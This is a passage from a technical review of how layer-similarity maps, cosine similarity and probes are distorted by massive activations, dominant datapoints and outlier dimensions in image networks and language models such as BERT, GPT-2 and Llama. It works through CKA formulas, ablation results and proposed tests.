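*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the middle of the network. It examines whether hidden states group sentences by meaning or by shared words.

Each of their tests has three sentences. An example starts from "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes". The second sentence expresses the same thing in other words, and the third keeps the original wording but replaces "open" with "closed". A layer passes if the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third. With $d_\ell$ for the distance between sentence vectors at layer $\ell$, and $a$, $p$ and $q$ for the original, the paraphrase and the misleading sentence, the condition is

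$$d_\ell(a,p)<\min\{d_\ell(a,q),\,d_\ell(p,q)\}.$$

They applied it to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and to two models trained to produce embeddings. One dataset had 4,752 sets of sentences like the one above. The other, about facts such as where a person was born, provided 125,000 comparisons.

When Rizwan and colleagues averaged all token states to represent a sentence, success often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Only later layers reliably separated real paraphrases from sentences with similar wording. On standard embedding tasks, performance in classification, retrieval and judging similarity also tended to rise at first, decline in the middle and recover towards the end. Reranking performance stayed about constant, and clustering mostly improved with depth. The weak region lay at about 40% to 60% of the depth, where entropy was at its lowest or had just begun to rise,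 and the layers that best separated sentences by meaning came after it.

Both studies' results could be correct for their own models and tasks. One study defines the middle as half of the network, a range that includes all of the weak region in the other. Their models also differ, and a probe for sentiment needs less detail than a test that depends on whether a box is open or closed. But the results can't both support a general rule that low entropy makes hidden states better at representing meaning, because under that rule the layers with the lowest entropy shouldn't be among the weakest.

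The averaged sentence vectors may contain an artifact of their own. Rizwan and colleagues' formula averages over all token positions. If these include a start token with a massive activation, its hidden state $s$ dominates the average. Write $u$ for the sum of the other tokens' states. They rescale each sentence vector to length 1, and when $s$ is much longer than $u$ the result is approximately

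$$\frac{s+u}{\|s+u\|}\approx\frac{s}{\|s\|}+\frac{u_\perp}{\|s\|},$$

where $u_\perp$ is the part of $u$ perpendicular to $s$. The first term is the same for every sentence with the same BOS token, so it cancels when two sentences are compared. What remains is the difference between two sums, and sums grow with the number of tokens. Without the start token, the rescaling would remove this effect of length.

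This could work against paraphrases. In the pizza example, the original and the misleading sentence both have nine words, but the paraphrase has eleven. If ordinary tokens share a common component, the two extra words move the sum along it even when the meaning is identical. Replacing one word may move the sum less, in which case the misleading sentence would be closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

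This explanation fits the three-sentence tests, where the dip appeared with averaged vectors, while performance with the last token alone mostly stagnated or improved slowly over the same layers. It would also account for a late recovery, since the vectors of ordinary tokens grow and the start token dominates the average less. The beginning of the dip fits less well, because a massive activation that appears in the first few layers should affect the averages long before 40% of the depth.

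Other results are harder to attribute to the start token. Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to identify each input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high at first, lowest around the middle half of the network, and partly recovered before falling again near the end. They applied the probes to each token separately, and their texts were 50 tokens long, so start tokens could account for at most 2% of the predictions, and most of the drop must come from ordinary tokens.

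The embedding model KaLM, which replaces Gemma 3's usual attention pattern with full attention, had a similar weak region even though its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. Rizwan and colleagues used only this model's last token for the standard embedding tasks, so neither falling entropy nor the averaging can explain the result.

Comparing base and instruction-tuned models also suggests a change in the middle layers. On the three-sentence tests, their curves matched closely up to about half the depth, after which the instruction-tuned models improved faster. An artifact that affected both kinds of model equally would not produce this difference.

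Rizwan and colleagues call their probes diagnostic and don't claim to have found a causal mechanism. They didn't edit hidden states in these tests, so massive activations could still influence ordinary tokens through attention. But token identity becomes harder to recover from ordinary tokens near the middle of the network, usually well after the start token's large values appear. The onset of massive activations can't explain why this change happens at that depth, and the change doesn't coincide with either border of the three-phase scheme.

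## Blocks of similar layers in image networks and language models

Maps that score the similarity of every pair of layers are also used to argue for stages of processing. A run of layers that all resemble one another forms a bright square, and the edges of the square look like boundaries. In image networks, researchers traced these squares to a small number of images with very large activations. Two more recent studies sort the layers of language models by similarity, and neither reports removing outliers first.

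### How linear CKA compares two layers

Most of these maps use linear CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the same inputs at two layers, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

This equals the cosine between the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of inputs, so a single oversized input can determine the value of CKA. The covariance score for Pythia 12B had the same form but compared pairs of coordinates, which meant that two oversized coordinates could determine its value.

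Suppose four ordinary inputs have the values 1, 1, −1, −1 at one layer and 1, −1, 1, −1 at another. The two layers group the inputs in unrelated ways, and CKA is 0. Now add a fifth input, with 0 in this coordinate and a value $a$ in a second coordinate where the other four have 0. If both layers contain the large value, the score is

$$\frac{(0.8a^2)^2}{(0.8a^2)^2+16}.$$

In a second comparison, two layers arrange the four ordinary inputs identically, but only the later layer contains the large value. The score is then $4/\sqrt{(0.8a^2)^2+16}$.

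| Value $a$ | Ordinary inputs rearranged, large value in both layers | Ordinary inputs unchanged, large value in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.0005 |

A single input can therefore make the layers in a block look the same even though they rearrange the representations of the other inputs. It can also create the block's edge, by making the layers on either side look different when those other representations haven't changed.

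CKA can also be written in terms of principal components:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances along the components of the two layers, up to a constant factor. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ have one entry per input, giving that input's position along the component. When the first component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, the score reduces to $\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2$. It then depends on which inputs stand out and hardly at all on the coordinates in which they do so. If the inputs are tokens and only the start tokens are enormous, $u_1$ separates start tokens from the rest at every layer that has the large values. CKA between these layers would be close to 1 even if the large vector pointed in a completely different direction at each of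 them.

### Blocks in image networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) mapped CKA in ResNets in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* ResNets are image classifiers whose layers, like a transformer's, mostly add updates to a running total. They trained ten copies of each network design from different random seeds, with depths from 14 to 224 layers and widths up to ten times the standard. They computed the maps on the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

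In the deeper or wider networks, a long run of layers had very high similarity scores with one another, forming a large block mostly in the last two of the network's three sections. The smaller networks had no large block, but they developed blocks when trained on fewer images, so blocks depend on a network's capacity relative to its data. Blocks also appeared in networks without residual connections, so they don't require a running total of layer outputs.

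In the layers of a block, the first principal component held a large share of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this component from the recorded activations and recomputed the CKA map, the block almost vanished. Removing the first component hardly changed the maps of networks without a block, where it held little variance, so removing a component does not by itself flatten a CKA map.

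Two training runs of the same large network could produce similar maps, but the activations inside one run's block were highly dissimilar to those inside the other's. Activations in layers outside the blocks were much more similar across runs. If a block marked a stage that the task requires, one might expect its activations to match across runs at least as well as those outside it.

### A few images behind each block

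Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) explained the difference in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. In ResNet-164 models trained on CIFAR-10, they measured how far each test image lay along the first component. Most images had small values, but a minority, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median. The same images dominated throughout a block, for example at layers 250 and 500. These layer numbers exceed 164 because they count every intermediate step.

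The dominant images shared a visual feature that depended on the random seed. They had blue backgrounds in one copy of the network and white backgrounds in another. To confirm that background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues took the top-left pixel of a dominant image and filled a whole image with its colour. These single-colour images produced even larger activations than the originals. The blue image strongly activated only the first copy, and the white image strongly activated only the second.

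They then ranked the test images by their values along the first component at layer 300 and excluded the highest-ranked ones from the CKA calculation. Excluding the top 10% eliminated the block in all three copies of ResNet-164 they examined, and excluding the top 1% was enough in one of them. This changed only the measurement, not the networks, so it gives direct evidence that the edges of these blocks were readout artifacts.

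Changing the similarity measure did not reliably eliminate the blocks. With a cosine kernel, which ignores norms, the dominant images still resembled one another and differed from the rest. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores two inputs by the distance between them, and under it the dominant images were far from the other images and often from one another. Linear CKA produced the strongest blocks, but under all three kernels, removing the dominant images eliminated any blocks that had appeared.

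Vision transformers have a similar pattern within single images. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that their outlier patches occur mainly in areas that resemble their surroundings, such as plain backgrounds, and that fewer than ten neurons appear to drive these outliers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists massive activations in language, vision and audio-visual speech models. It is therefore natural to extend the idea from dominant images to dominant tokens, although Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks on small datasets and left language models to later work.

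### Removing the component and deleting the layers

In the 2020 study, Nguyen and colleagues also deleted parts of the trained networks. A ResNet consists of small groups of layers, each bypassed by a residual connection, so deleting a group removes only its update to the running total. They deleted groups one after another, working backwards from the end of each of the network's three sections, and measured test accuracy. In networks with a block, deleting groups from the middle section had little effect, and accuracy stayed flat where the block lay. The same deletions reduced accuracy more in networks without a block. The study shows accuracy only as curves, so the exact loss is hard to state, but across seeds it seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was.

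Removing the dominant component from the recorded activations tests whether it makes the layers look alike. This doesn't change the network's computation, so it can't show what the network relies on. Deleting layers tests whether the network needs their updates, but the residual connection still carries the dominant component past the missing layers. The flat accuracy curve therefore can't show whether the network relies on that component.

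The layers in a block do compute something, despite the flat curve. Each layer applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and a layer could be purely linear if its ReLUs never switched on or off. Nguyen and colleagues found about the same proportion of active ReLUs inside and outside the blocks, so the layers inside still transform their input nonlinearly. The map without the first component is consistent with this, since the block of near-identical layers no longer appears in it.

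The tests suggest that layers inside a block keep changing the activations of most images, but that these changes add little to classification. Linear probes support the second point, since their accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block but barely improved inside a block. A few dominant images can't account for this plateau, because probe accuracy counts every image equally. The layers may well be redundant, even though the bright square on the map is not good evidence of it. Excess capacity could explain both the redundancy and the square, because it would give a network spare layers and also let it develop an oversized response to background colour.

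Neither test edits the dominant component in a running network. In the closest experiment, from the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained new networks with a penalty that applied whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20% of the variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall. ResNet-164 scored 94.5% on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 94.4% without it, and a network of depth 218 scored 75.1% on CIFAR-100 with the penalty and 74.1% without it. A network can therefore do the task without the dominant component, but a network that has already learned to use that component might still depend on it. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the penalty may affect accuracy in ways unrelated to the block.

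### The three phases in CAST

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) infer functional phases in language models from blocks of similar layers. They report that CKA divides the layers of GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model into feature extraction, compression and specialisation phases. They conclude that these phases "represent fundamentally different computational operations".

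Fu and colleagues used 2,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, each between 100 and 512 tokens long. They stacked the hidden states of all tokens into one matrix per layer and don't mention excluding start tokens, other tokens with large norms, or outlier dimensions. They fitted linear maps between layers using states taken after layer normalisation and before the residual connection. The CKA analysis presumably used the same states, though they don't say so.

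These choices make the map less exposed to massive activations than linear CKA on the residual stream would be. Normalisation gives all tokens roughly the same length before the learned gains. The phases also come from an RBF kernel,

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\gamma\|x-y\|^2},$$

with $\gamma$ set from the median distance between tokens. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so an enormous token can't produce an enormous entry. With one start token per 512-token text, only about 0.4% of the entries in the kernel table involve a start token, or 2% for texts of 100 tokens. The blocks in image networks survived a change of kernel, but there the dominant images made up 2 of 128 in one sampled batch and 14 of 128 in another.

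An outlier dimension is a greater threat to this analysis. If one coordinate is large and variable at every token, it affects every distance, and normalising each token doesn't make it smaller relative to the other coordinates. A single dimension can also dominate cosine similarity.

The evidence for the phases has other weaknesses. The figure with the CKA map doesn't name the model. Its caption says that similarity between neighbouring layers "peaks" at the phase boundaries, but similarity should dip at a boundary between unlike phases. Fu and colleagues took their names for GPT-2's layers, such as "Syntax Analysis", from earlier studies, so the names don't independently confirm the phases.

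Effective rank also supports the compression phase. Here it is the number of singular values of a fitted linear map that exceed a small fraction of the largest. In GPT-2 it drops from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then climbs to 756 at layer 11. One very large singular value raises the cutoff for all the others, so the drop need not mean that most directions shrank. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis on features that approximate an RBF kernel, effective rank stayed high throughout. They treat the two results as complementary, but if large values had caused the drop, a measure that limits their influence would also give this result.

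They also resampled the texts 20 times and found the drop in the same layers every time, so it isn't an accident of sampling. It could still be an artifact of start tokens or outlier dimensions, because every sample contains them.

The first test of the CKA phases would change only the activations used to compute CKA, leaving the forward pass intact. One could recompute the RBF map without start tokens and other tokens of unusual norm, then without outlier dimensions, and then without either, choosing $\gamma$ again each time. If the blocks vanished, the CKA map would no longer be evidence for the phases. If the blocks remained, editing activations during the forward pass could test whether they depend on large values that influence other tokens through attention. GPT-2 would be easier to use for this second test than Llama-3.2-1B, because Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations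 barely affects GPT-2 but ruins Llama-3.2-1B. The claim that layers in different phases perform different operations would still need evidence on what the layers do, for example from deleting or swapping layers within and across phases.

### Cosine and CKA disagree about layer groups

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, use similarity maps to shrink language models. They group the layers, keep one from each group, delete the rest and fine-tune what is left. They map 13 models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 512 web texts of 128 tokens each. For each text and layer, they average the hidden states over all positions. They then compare layers by either linear CKA or the mean cosine similarity between the averaged states.

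They emphasise that, among layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8, non-adjacent pairs are 3.6 to 15.9 times as numerous as adjacent ones. Much of this difference arises because there are far more non-adjacent pairs to begin with. A model with 28 layers has 27 adjacent pairs and 351 others. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the 27 adjacent pairs reach 0.8, compared with 125 of the 351 others. In Gemma-2-2B every pair reaches 0.8, so the map has no boundaries at that threshold.

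The two scores can also group the layers very differently. The next table gives the share of layers in the largest group when a model with $L$ layers is divided into $L/2$ groups. Usama and Jung call a division degenerate if this share exceeds 40% or if the group sizes are too uneven by an entropy measure.

| Model | Non-adjacent pairs with CKA of at least 0.8 | Largest group, cosine | Largest group, CKA |
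|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 555 of 595 | 58% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 138 of 351 | 54% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 114 of 595 | 50% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 300 of 300 | 46% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 182 of 465 | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 125 of 351 | 21% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 376 of 465 | 19% | 25% |

Cosine gave degenerate divisions in the first four models but in none of the other nine, while CKA gave none in any model. Choosing layers by cosine led to a perplexity 25.3 points higher on average than choosing them by CKA in the four degenerate cases, but 9.3 points lower in the other nine models.

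A large constant activation could produce a degenerate cosine division. A start-token activation of 2,557, the size found in LLaMA2-7B, would still be about 20 after averaging over 128 positions, or 100 times the median magnitude. CKA subtracts the mean over texts, which removes most of a value that hardly varies between them. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract this mean, so all layers that contain the constant would look alike and could end up in one group. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also have massive activations and their cosine divisions are balanced.

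Usama and Jung instead suggest that cosine fails when the information is concentrated at a few positions. They measured this concentration in three models, none among the four degenerate cases. In Mistral-7B, the top 5% of positions held 68.4% of the variance across positions, compared with about 15% in the other two models. Yet Mistral's cosine division is not degenerate. They attribute the concentration to sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a token can attend. Such windows usually span thousands of tokens and would make no difference in 128-token texts. A few tokens with massive activations would be a simpler explanation, and the largest outlier they list for Mistral, 412.8, is large enough to count as a massive activation.

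Layers in the same group were also not interchangeable. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Usama and Jung kept the groups fixed and changed only which layer they retained. After fine-tuning, perplexity was 449.88 when they retained the layer most similar to its group and 35.25 when they retained the one that most changed the direction of its input. If the layers in a group had performed the same function, the choice should have mattered far less.

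One group in Qwen2.5-7B contains layers 0 to 2 and 25 to 27. The logit lens predicts the next token correctly 2% of the time at one end of this group and 78% at the other. Skipping one of its layers raises perplexity by 312.4 on average, compared with about 4 for layers 7 to 17. The layers whose removal raises perplexity most are therefore grouped together, the opposite of what the deletions in ResNets would suggest.

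These six layers might differ from the middle ones because massive activations are absent at both ends of the network. Usama and Jung don't report removing outliers to test this. Dropping the first token before averaging would probably not be enough, because in Delisle and Tan's measurements it left the dominant component of Qwen-2.5-7B almost unchanged. A better test would find every token whose norm is several times the median at any layer, exclude those tokens from every layer, and then group the layers again.

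## Outlier dimensions in BERT, GPT-2 and the last layer of recent models

A coordinate that is large at most tokens can distort a similarity score as badly as enormous activations at a few tokens can. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the distortion is easy to trace. Researchers have used this to link changes in the late layers of BERT and GPT-2 to one to three coordinates, but their studies seem to disagree on whether the models need those coordinates. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies set to zero and in how many layers.

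### One coordinate's share of the cosine

The cosine similarity of two hidden states $u$ and $v$ with $d$ coordinates is

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and each term is one coordinate's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and XLNet, a model that learns to predict words in varying orders. All four have 12 layers and 768 coordinates.

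A few "rogue dimensions" supplied most of the mean cosine similarity in the later layers. One coordinate accounted for 88.4% of it in layer 11 of BERT and 99.6% in layer 11 of XLNet, and three together accounted for 97.2% in GPT-2's last layer. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would account for 0.13%.

This produces an apparent boundary in XLNet, where the mean cosine similarity almost triples between layers 5 and 6 and jumps again between layers 7 and 8. Multiplying the mean by the largest coordinate's share of it gives that coordinate's contribution, and the remainder comes from the other coordinates.

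| XLNet layer | Mean cosine | From the largest coordinate | From the other 767 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.177 | 0.124 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.514 | 0.467 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.563 | 0.530 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.826 | 0.811 | 0.015 |

Both jumps come entirely from the largest coordinate. The other coordinates' contribution shrinks, at least partly because the largest coordinate lengthens the vectors and the formula divides by their lengths.

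A coordinate with the same large value at every token would push all cosines towards 1, but the other coordinates would still determine which pairs of tokens are more similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether rogue dimensions also determine this by recomputing the cosines without those dimensions. The table gives the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain ($r^2$).

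| Layer | BERT, one removed | GPT-2, one removed | GPT-2, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.343 | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.894 | 0.797 |
| 9 | 0.219 | 0.921 | 0.490 |
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.947 | 0.428 |
| 11 | 0.046 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| 12 | 0.213 | 0.819 | 0.232 |

In layer 11 of BERT, removing one coordinate almost completely changes which tokens look similar. In GPT-2, removing one has little effect at that layer, because three coordinates contribute about 27% each and the remaining two still dominate. An experimenter who stopped after one could wrongly clear the rogue dimensions. (The published columns for three and five removed coordinates are identical for all four models, and the RoBERTa and XLNet rows repeat the results for Euclidean distance, so the table here leaves them out.)

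With Euclidean distance, the break in GPT-2 appears elsewhere, between layers 10 and 11. Distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explain 2% of the variation in the original distances at layer 10 but 97% at layer 11. The first token of each text is a likely reason, because its massive activations dominate the variance in GPT-2's middle layers and Euclidean distance, unlike cosine, doesn't divide by vector length. If so, these activations must shrink between layers 10 and 11. First tokens can't explain the high mean cosine, though, because the texts were 128 tokens long and fewer than 2% of random token pairs include one. The coordinates that raise the mean cosine must therefore be large at other tokens too.

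### Layer profiles after removal or rescaling

In 2019, Ethayarajh used cosine similarity to describe how word representations in BERT and GPT-2 change with depth. In GPT-2's last layer, almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the same word in two contexts was hardly more similar than two random words. This suggested that late layers replace a word's identity with its context.

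Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the mean cosine from the recorded states and repeated the analysis. The mean cosine stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model. Instances of the same word remained clearly more similar than random words at all depths, and the similarity of words within a sentence rose steadily. Most of the late change in Ethayarajh's profiles was therefore a readout artifact.

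However, the limit of 0.25 probably doesn't hold for GPT-2's embeddings, where many coordinates contribute to the high similarity. Their mean cosine was 0.484 and no coordinate supplied more than 5.4% of it, so removing five coordinates should leave at least about 0.36.

Standardising keeps all the coordinates but puts them on the same scale:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over a corpus. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They represented each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 sentences. With the raw states, agreement with the human ratings dropped in late layers. After standardising, late layers agreed with people about as well as middle layers, or better.

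Subtracting the mean without rescaling did not fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, whose rogue dimensions vary widely. In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the other coordinates average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If coordinate 667 were 180 at every token, the mean cosine would be about 0.99. The measured mean is 0.884, so the coordinate must be much smaller at some tokens, and subtracting the mean does not remove this variation. Removing the top seven principal components also failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

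The choice of correction therefore affects the conclusion, because a late drop that survives centring may still disappear under standardising. But standardising also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, so it improves a readout only if those coordinates contain useful information. The human ratings provided an independent check on whether they do.

### Zeroing one layer or all of them

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity matter to the model's predictions. They made the edit through LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm:

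$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-m}{s}+\beta_i,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's coordinates, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned weights. Setting both weights to zero makes $y_i$ zero for every token.

In BERT, LayerNorm comes after each block's update, so $y$ is the hidden state itself, and zeroing the two weights is the same as zeroing the activation. In GPT-2, LayerNorm comes before a block, so the edit removes the coordinate from that block's input but leaves it in the residual stream. In both models the edit comes after the division by $s$, so the other coordinates do not grow at that step, whereas they did grow when researchers zeroed massive activations in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B.

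Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one dimension in one layer at a time, testing only the last four layers, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed on average over 10,000 predictions. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions, which dominate cosine similarity, had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's contribution to cosine similarity and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

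In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reached what looks like the opposite result. They searched for coordinates whose LayerNorm weights were unusually large in many layers, and in BERT-base they found two, 308 and 381. They set both weights of each coordinate to zero in the final LayerNorm of every layer, a total of 48 numbers. The table gives the loss on masked words, with an equal number of random coordinates zeroed as a control.

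| Model | Unedited | Random coordinates zeroed | All outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |

The increase in RoBERTa's loss multiplies its perplexity by about 350. In XLNet, zeroing two coordinates in every layer raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4.

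The number of edited layers explains much of the conflict. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT's outliers in only the last layer, the model still worked, but the loss rose as they included more of the earlier layers. An early edit affects every later block, while an edit to the last layer can affect only the output step. In that step, a coordinate adds its value times a token's output weight to that token's score. If it adds about the same amount to every score, softmax cancels the addition.

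The results may conflict partly because the papers chose coordinates differently. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked coordinates by their contribution to cosine similarity. For XLNet, Kovaleva and colleagues picked the coordinates that did the most damage when zeroed, which may not be the same ones.

GPT-2's layers don't end in a LayerNorm, so Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the weights and biases that the feed-forward blocks use to write to a coordinate. The removal was incomplete because the embeddings and attention blocks could still write to it. Disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

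The effect also depended on when the outliers were zeroed. BERT-base scored 84.1% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Zeroing both outliers after the model had been trained for the task lowered its score by 27.9 points, but zeroing them before that training lowered it by only 1.4. The task therefore doesn't require these coordinates, although a model trained with them intact comes to depend on them.

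None of these experiments included mean-ablation, so the damage may come from losing the coordinate's constant part, its variation, or both. A simple test would be to set LayerNorm's $\gamma_i$ to zero and $\beta_i$ to the coordinate's average in that layer, which would keep the constant and remove the variation. If BERT then worked normally, its outliers would resemble the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B.

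### Two outliers that matter at different depths

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the all-layer edit on BERT-base with five training runs per task. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4% without coordinate 308, to 73.2% without 381 and to 58.4% without both. They then zeroed the same LayerNorm weights in one layer at a time.

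Removing coordinate 381 raised the masked-word loss most in layers 4 to 6, where its size also correlated most strongly with how common the token is in the training data. The size of coordinate 308 correlated with token frequency in the early layers, but removing it raised the loss most in the late ones, around layers 10 and 11. RoBERTa had a similar pair, with coordinate 588 behaving roughly like 381 and coordinate 77 like 308.

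A plot of damage against depth would therefore suggest an important stage in the middle of BERT for 381 and near the end for 308. Size is a poor guide to where either does the most damage, since the damage from 308 peaks where its link with frequency has weakened. The effect of 308 on the loss was smaller again at the last layer, and Puccetti and colleagues suggest this is because no later layer receives the change. This supports the explanation for why Timkey and van Schijndel saw so little effect at that layer. Their tests also started at layer 9, too late to detect the peak for 381.

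Part of the damage may spread through attention. In an example sentence, many heads in layer 10 of BERT directed most tokens' attention to special tokens and punctuation. This pattern vanished when Puccetti and colleagues zeroed both outliers in all layers. Over 1,500 texts, tokens with larger values in dimensions 308 and 381 also tended to receive more attention, except in some early and late layers. This second result is only a correlation, but it fits the role of large values in attention sinks.

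### Does token frequency cause outliers?

Puccetti and colleagues tested whether frequency causes the outliers by training three copies of a smaller BERT from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The first copy's text had a separator token after every sentence. The second copy's text had one only at the end of each 256-token text, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third copy's text kept the separators after sentences, but random rare tokens replaced many of the common tokens.

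| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after each 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model developed no outlier nearly as damaging as those in the other two. This supports frequency as a cause, but replacing words at random also makes text harder to predict. The model was worse overall, and Puccetti and colleagues accept that this could partly explain the smaller effect.

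The damage rose from 12.7 to 31.8 points when separators were made rarer, even though rarer separators should have weakened the outliers if very frequent tokens drive them. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the second model had only one important outlier and relied on it more. The difference could also be due to chance, because there was only one model per condition.

Results from other kinds of model give mixed support to the word-frequency explanation. Puccetti and colleagues found no such outliers in a protein model or an audio model, both with vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two in an image transformer, which has no word frequencies. Zeroing these two dimensions lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 categories but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on one with ten. Skewed word frequencies may contribute to outliers in language models, but they can't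 be the only cause in every transformer.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the coordinates that are large just before a model predicts a word. They gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and recorded the last-layer state at the end of each passage. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all recorded values. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among its 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates, and none of these outliers is a massive activation.

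The edit zeroed either the outlier activations in the last layer or all the other activations in that layer. These values go straight into the output matrix, so the edit affects no other layer. Accuracy in the table is the share of passages for which the model's top prediction was the correct next token.

| Model | Outliers | Unedited | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Tokens most favoured by the outliers |
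|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | "the", "a", "D" |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | "the", "a", space |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | "in", comma, opening bracket |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | "the", space, comma |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | space, "the", comma |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | "I" |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | space |
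| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | none |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. This prediction is crude but sometimes right, since "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers. With the outliers zeroed, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504.

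Macocco and colleagues then split each token's score (its logit) into two sums. If $c_i$ is the last-layer value at coordinate $i$, $u_{ti}$ the corresponding output weight for token $t$, and $O$ the set of outliers,

$$\mathrm{logit}_t=\sum_{i\in O}c_i\,u_{ti}+\sum_{i\notin O}c_i\,u_{ti}.$$

In Pythia-12B, the outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the", even in contexts where the model predicted "States". In those contexts, the other coordinates gave "States" a larger total. The outliers therefore act "like a constant term" that favours common words, and the other coordinates override them when a different word fits the context.

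This suggests that replacing the last-layer outliers with their averages would harm the model's performance much less than zeroing them, though Macocco and colleagues did not test this. The averages would need to come from the last layer, since most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers.

OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and StableLM-12B do not fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to a token's score largely cancel, so zeroing them has little effect. Zeroing the outliers in StableLM-12B lowers accuracy by 19 points, but they do not favour any particular token.

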